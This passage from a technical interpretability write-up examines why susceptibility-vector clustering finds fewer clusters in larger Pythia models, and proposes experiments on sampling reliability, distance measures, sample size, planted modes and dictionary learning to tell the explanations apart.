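The count would be hard to interpret even with a perfect search, because it depends on how finely the search splits each pattern. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear measure of cluster quality. A tight cluster also need not reflect anything the model has learned. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) computed susceptibilities for pairs of answers used to train a reward model, and 2,504 pairs had exactly the same values. This happened because a processing error had cut off the text before the answers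 began, so the two answers in each pair were identical. A cluster search would probably have found this group easily.

The share of tokens covered, counting each token once, is a better measure than the number of clusters. If the 249 clusters in Pythia-1.4B have the same average size as those in Pythia-14M and do not overlap, they cover 31% of the sample, compared with 64% in Pythia-14M. But if they average 2,000 tokens, coverage is the same in both models, and the lower count reflects larger clusters. The published results don't include the cluster sizes needed to tell which case is correct.

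Another useful piece of evidence is *agreement between independent chains*. Each model has four chains, so one can cluster the tokens using two of them, cluster them again using the other two, and compare the two clusterings with the adjusted Rand index. A cluster that appears in only one of the two is probably an artifact of the random draws.

The chains also need checking. Ji and colleagues applied two standard tests to one set of runs on Pythia-1B. The first compares variation between chains with variation within them. The second requires an *effective sample size*, the equivalent number of independent draws, of more than 400. Each run had four chains of 1,024 draws, but only 405 of 630 matched pairs of runs passed. The cluster study has 400 draws per model in total, so it could hardly pass the second test even if every draw were independent.

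The most demanding measure is *held-out prediction*, which tests whether the vectors or clusters predict something that was not used to produce them. Wang, Donoway and Murfet did this by retraining a 9-billion-parameter reward model that tended to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. They first measured how giving each of 74,508 training pairs more weight would affect the loss on easy, normal and hard test questions. In the hard questions, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. They then reweighted the pairs to lower the loss on hard questions and retrained the model. Over five random seeds, accuracy on hard questions rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. Reweighting by answer length alone performed far worse.

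Susceptibilities can therefore carry useful information in a model more than six times the size of Pythia-1.4B, even without clusters. But this measurement is much easier, with three values per training pair instead of 410 per token. None of the three values concerns a single component. Wang and colleagues also chose the target and strength of the reweighting after trying several. The result shows that sampling can work at this scale, but it doesn't establish that sampling worked for the Pythia vectors.

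### Five experiments and their predictions

Each explanation, taken alone, predicts a different pattern of results in the larger models:

| Experiment | Poor sampling | Unreliable distances | More patterns per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| More draws | Vectors become more repeatable and clusters return | Little change if the vectors are already repeatable | Little change |
| 32 random components | No gain | More clusters if vector length is the problem | No gain |
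| Ten times as many tokens | Little change | Small gain | Many new clusters |
| Same planted modes, larger models | Count falls until sampling improves | Count falls even with exact vectors | Count stays the same |
| Dictionary tested on new chains | Poor predictions | Good predictions with one atom per token | Good predictions only with several atoms |

The causes can also act together, so a mixed pattern is quite possible. The same experiments should include Pythia-14M, because a change that adds clusters to every model doesn't explain why the models differ.

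### More draws and repeatable vectors

The first experiment measures *split-half reliability*, the correlation between the vectors from one pair of chains and those from the other pair. Four chains allow three such splits. If $r$ is this correlation and the errors are independent, the reliability with $m$ times as many draws as in one half should be

$$r_m=\frac{m\,r}{1+(m-1)\,r}.$$

If $r$ is 0.5, the vectors from all four chains have a reliability of 0.67, and four times as many draws would raise it to 0.89. A sample of 20,000 tokens would be enough to measure this, so each draw would take much less compute, although recovering the clusters would still require all 780,000 tokens.

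One could also discard draws from Pythia-14M until its vectors are only as reliable as those of Pythia-1.4B. If its cluster count then falls to about 250, random sampling error is enough to explain the larger model's lower count. If it stays near 500, something else must be removing clusters in the larger model.

More draws could help even if distances are the main problem, because sampling error may cause much of the noise in the extra coordinates. Comparing how repeatable the vectors are can separate the two explanations. If Pythia-1.4B's vectors are as repeatable as Pythia-14M's but still give half as many clusters, sampling error is not the main difference. However, chains that drift into similarly damaged networks will also produce repeatable vectors, so researchers should record the loss of the sampled networks too.

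### Fewer components

The second experiment keeps 32 randomly chosen components of a large model, rebuilds the graph and repeats the search with many subsets. It requires no new sampling. A random subset of Pythia-1.4B would contain about 30 attention heads, whereas Pythia-14M's vectors appear to cover 24 heads, six MLP blocks and two other components. Drawing each type separately to match Pythia-14M's mix would make the comparison fairer.

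If a random subset of the components gives more clusters than the full vector, long vectors are a problem in themselves. A fall in the number of clusters is harder to interpret, because removing components at random also removes useful ones. Suppose that 20 of 410 components separate two groups, and that the gap between the groups is 1.1 standard deviations with all 410. A random subset of 32 contains one or two of the useful components on average, and the gap shrinks to about 0.3 standard deviations. Fewer than one such subset in 200 would separate the groups better than the full vector. The distance explanation could therefore be right even if nearly every random subset gives fewer clusters.

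The count may also change very little. In the small model Baker and colleagues studied, a few directions account for most of the susceptibilities. If the same is true of Pythia-1.4B, 32 components may contain most of the information in 410.

The reverse experiment, which adds 378 columns to Pythia-14M's 32, is easier to interpret. Each new column is a copy of an existing one with its values shuffled among the tokens, so it keeps the same values but carries no information about the tokens. If the count stays near 510 even in this extreme case, irrelevant coordinates cannot explain the drop. If it falls far below 249, the extra components in Pythia-1.4B must contain some useful signal.

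### Ten times as many tokens

With 7.8 million tokens, patterns that were too rare to form clusters would have enough examples to do so. For example, if six yes-or-no patterns split a group of average size, each part would have about 150 tokens instead of 15.

Under the quantization hypothesis of Michaud and co-authors, a sample ten times as large would contain a roughly estimated 6,500 skills with at least 46 examples each, compared with about 770 in the present sample. If the larger models have learned more patterns, their cluster counts should grow faster than Pythia-14M's, which should level off once most of the patterns it has learned have clusters.

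Adding more tokens does little to reduce sampling error, because all tokens share the same draws. If the problem is irrelevant coordinates, more tokens improve the mix of neighbours only slightly, because the number of outsiders near each token grows along with the token's own group.

A cluster of 976 tokens would grow to almost 10,000, which is about as far as the random walk reaches, so the search might reject it as part of the main body. To avoid this, the walk should reach about 100,000 tokens, while the minimum size and the number of neighbours stay the same.

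This experiment could take up to 48,000 processor-hours for Pythia-1.4B if most of the computation goes into the token losses. Researchers could first run a smaller test by repeating the search on random halves and tenths of the existing tokens. If the number of clusters still rises steeply between half the sample and the full sample in the large models but not in Pythia-14M, more tokens would probably reveal more clusters.

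### Planted modes

With artificial text, the researcher can decide how many patterns the search should find, a number nobody knows for ordinary text. The simplest design gives each of 500 contexts its own next token, which makes each context-token pair a separate mode. A harder version would make every token depend on several patterns.

The experiment should vary model size and the patterns in the text separately. Suppose models of several sizes have all learned the same 500 modes, as their losses would show. If larger models still give fewer clusters, they cannot be responding to more of the planted patterns, so the measurement must have become worse. If the number of clusters stays the same across sizes but falls as each token depends on more patterns, this supports the richer-model explanation.

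With artificial text, researchers could also measure the responses $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ directly and so test whether larger models respond to more modes. The calculation includes tokens that never follow a given context, so it is practical only with a small vocabulary and few contexts.

Another useful test would be to run the search on artificial vectors, without a language model. A researcher could sum known patterns in 32, 56, 158 and 410 dimensions, add a chosen amount of noise, and count how many groups the search finds, misses or reports twice.

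Success on artificial data may not carry over to real text. Ji and colleagues ranked the components of Pythia-1B by estimated learning coefficient and by the effect of removing each component. The rank correlation between the two was 0.64 on artificial bracket strings but only 0.16 on natural text with brackets.

### A dictionary tested on new chains

In the last experiment, a researcher fits a dictionary to vectors from two chains, then uses it to predict the same tokens' vectors from the other two chains. The atoms and each token's weights must stay fixed, because weights refitted to the second set would also fit its noise.

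Testing on new tokens from the same chains would not be enough, because sampling error can look like a pattern in the text. The estimate for component $C$ from $N$ draws is

$$\hat\chi^C_{xy}=-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big(\phi_C(w_t)-\bar\phi_C\big)\big(\ell_{xy}(w_t)-L(w_t)\big),$$

where $\bar\phi_C$ is the average of $\phi_C$ over the draws. Each column of the data is therefore a weighted sum of $N$ lists of token losses, one list per draw. With too few draws, these lists leave shared errors in the data, such as the shift in all digits described earlier. An atom for such a shift would also fit digits outside the training set, so new tokens would not expose it.

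Even noise without any such pattern can improve the fit. In 409 dimensions, the best five of 5,000 random atoms can account for about 13% of the variance in a vector of pure noise.

Testing the dictionary on new chains reveals both problems. Suppose half of the variance in each vector is real and half is independent sampling error. A dictionary that reproduces the first set of vectors perfectly, including the errors, explains 100% of the variance in that set. Its predictions for the second set, from the new chains, contain the old errors but not the new ones, so they explain none of the variance there. A dictionary that learned only the real half would explain 50% in both sets. The fairest score therefore compares the variance explained in the second set with the vectors' reliability, which is the upper limit.

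The researcher can distinguish hidden groups from mixtures by varying the number of atoms per token. If one atom predicts the second set almost as well as five, most tokens have a single dominant pattern, and the search missed groups that exist. If five do much better, the vectors are more likely to be mixtures, although a continuous curve could give the same result. Training should continue until dictionaries from different random starts stop becoming more alike, because Liu found the reconstruction error levels off long before that.

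### Matching the remedy to the cause

If the vectors are unreliable, the remedy is better sampling, with more draws if the sampled networks still predict text well and draws closer to the trained weights if they don't.

If the vectors are reliable and one atom per token is enough, the vectors contain the information needed to separate the groups, but the distance measure obscures it. Weighting the components by reliability or whitening the vectors may then recover the groups. Whitening can fail, however, because an accurate estimate of a matrix can still have a very inaccurate inverse, a problem Wang and colleagues mention in connection with reweighting training data. Small errors matter greatly in directions where the matrix is close to zero. *Ridge regularisation* limits this effect in whitening by replacing $\Sigma^{-1}$ in the distance with $(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the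 identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. Directions with little variance then get less extra weight.

A dictionary is the right remedy if the vectors are reliable but representing each one takes several atoms. It is more practical to fix the sampling first, because a distance measure or dictionary fitted to noisy vectors would have to be refitted once the vectors improved.
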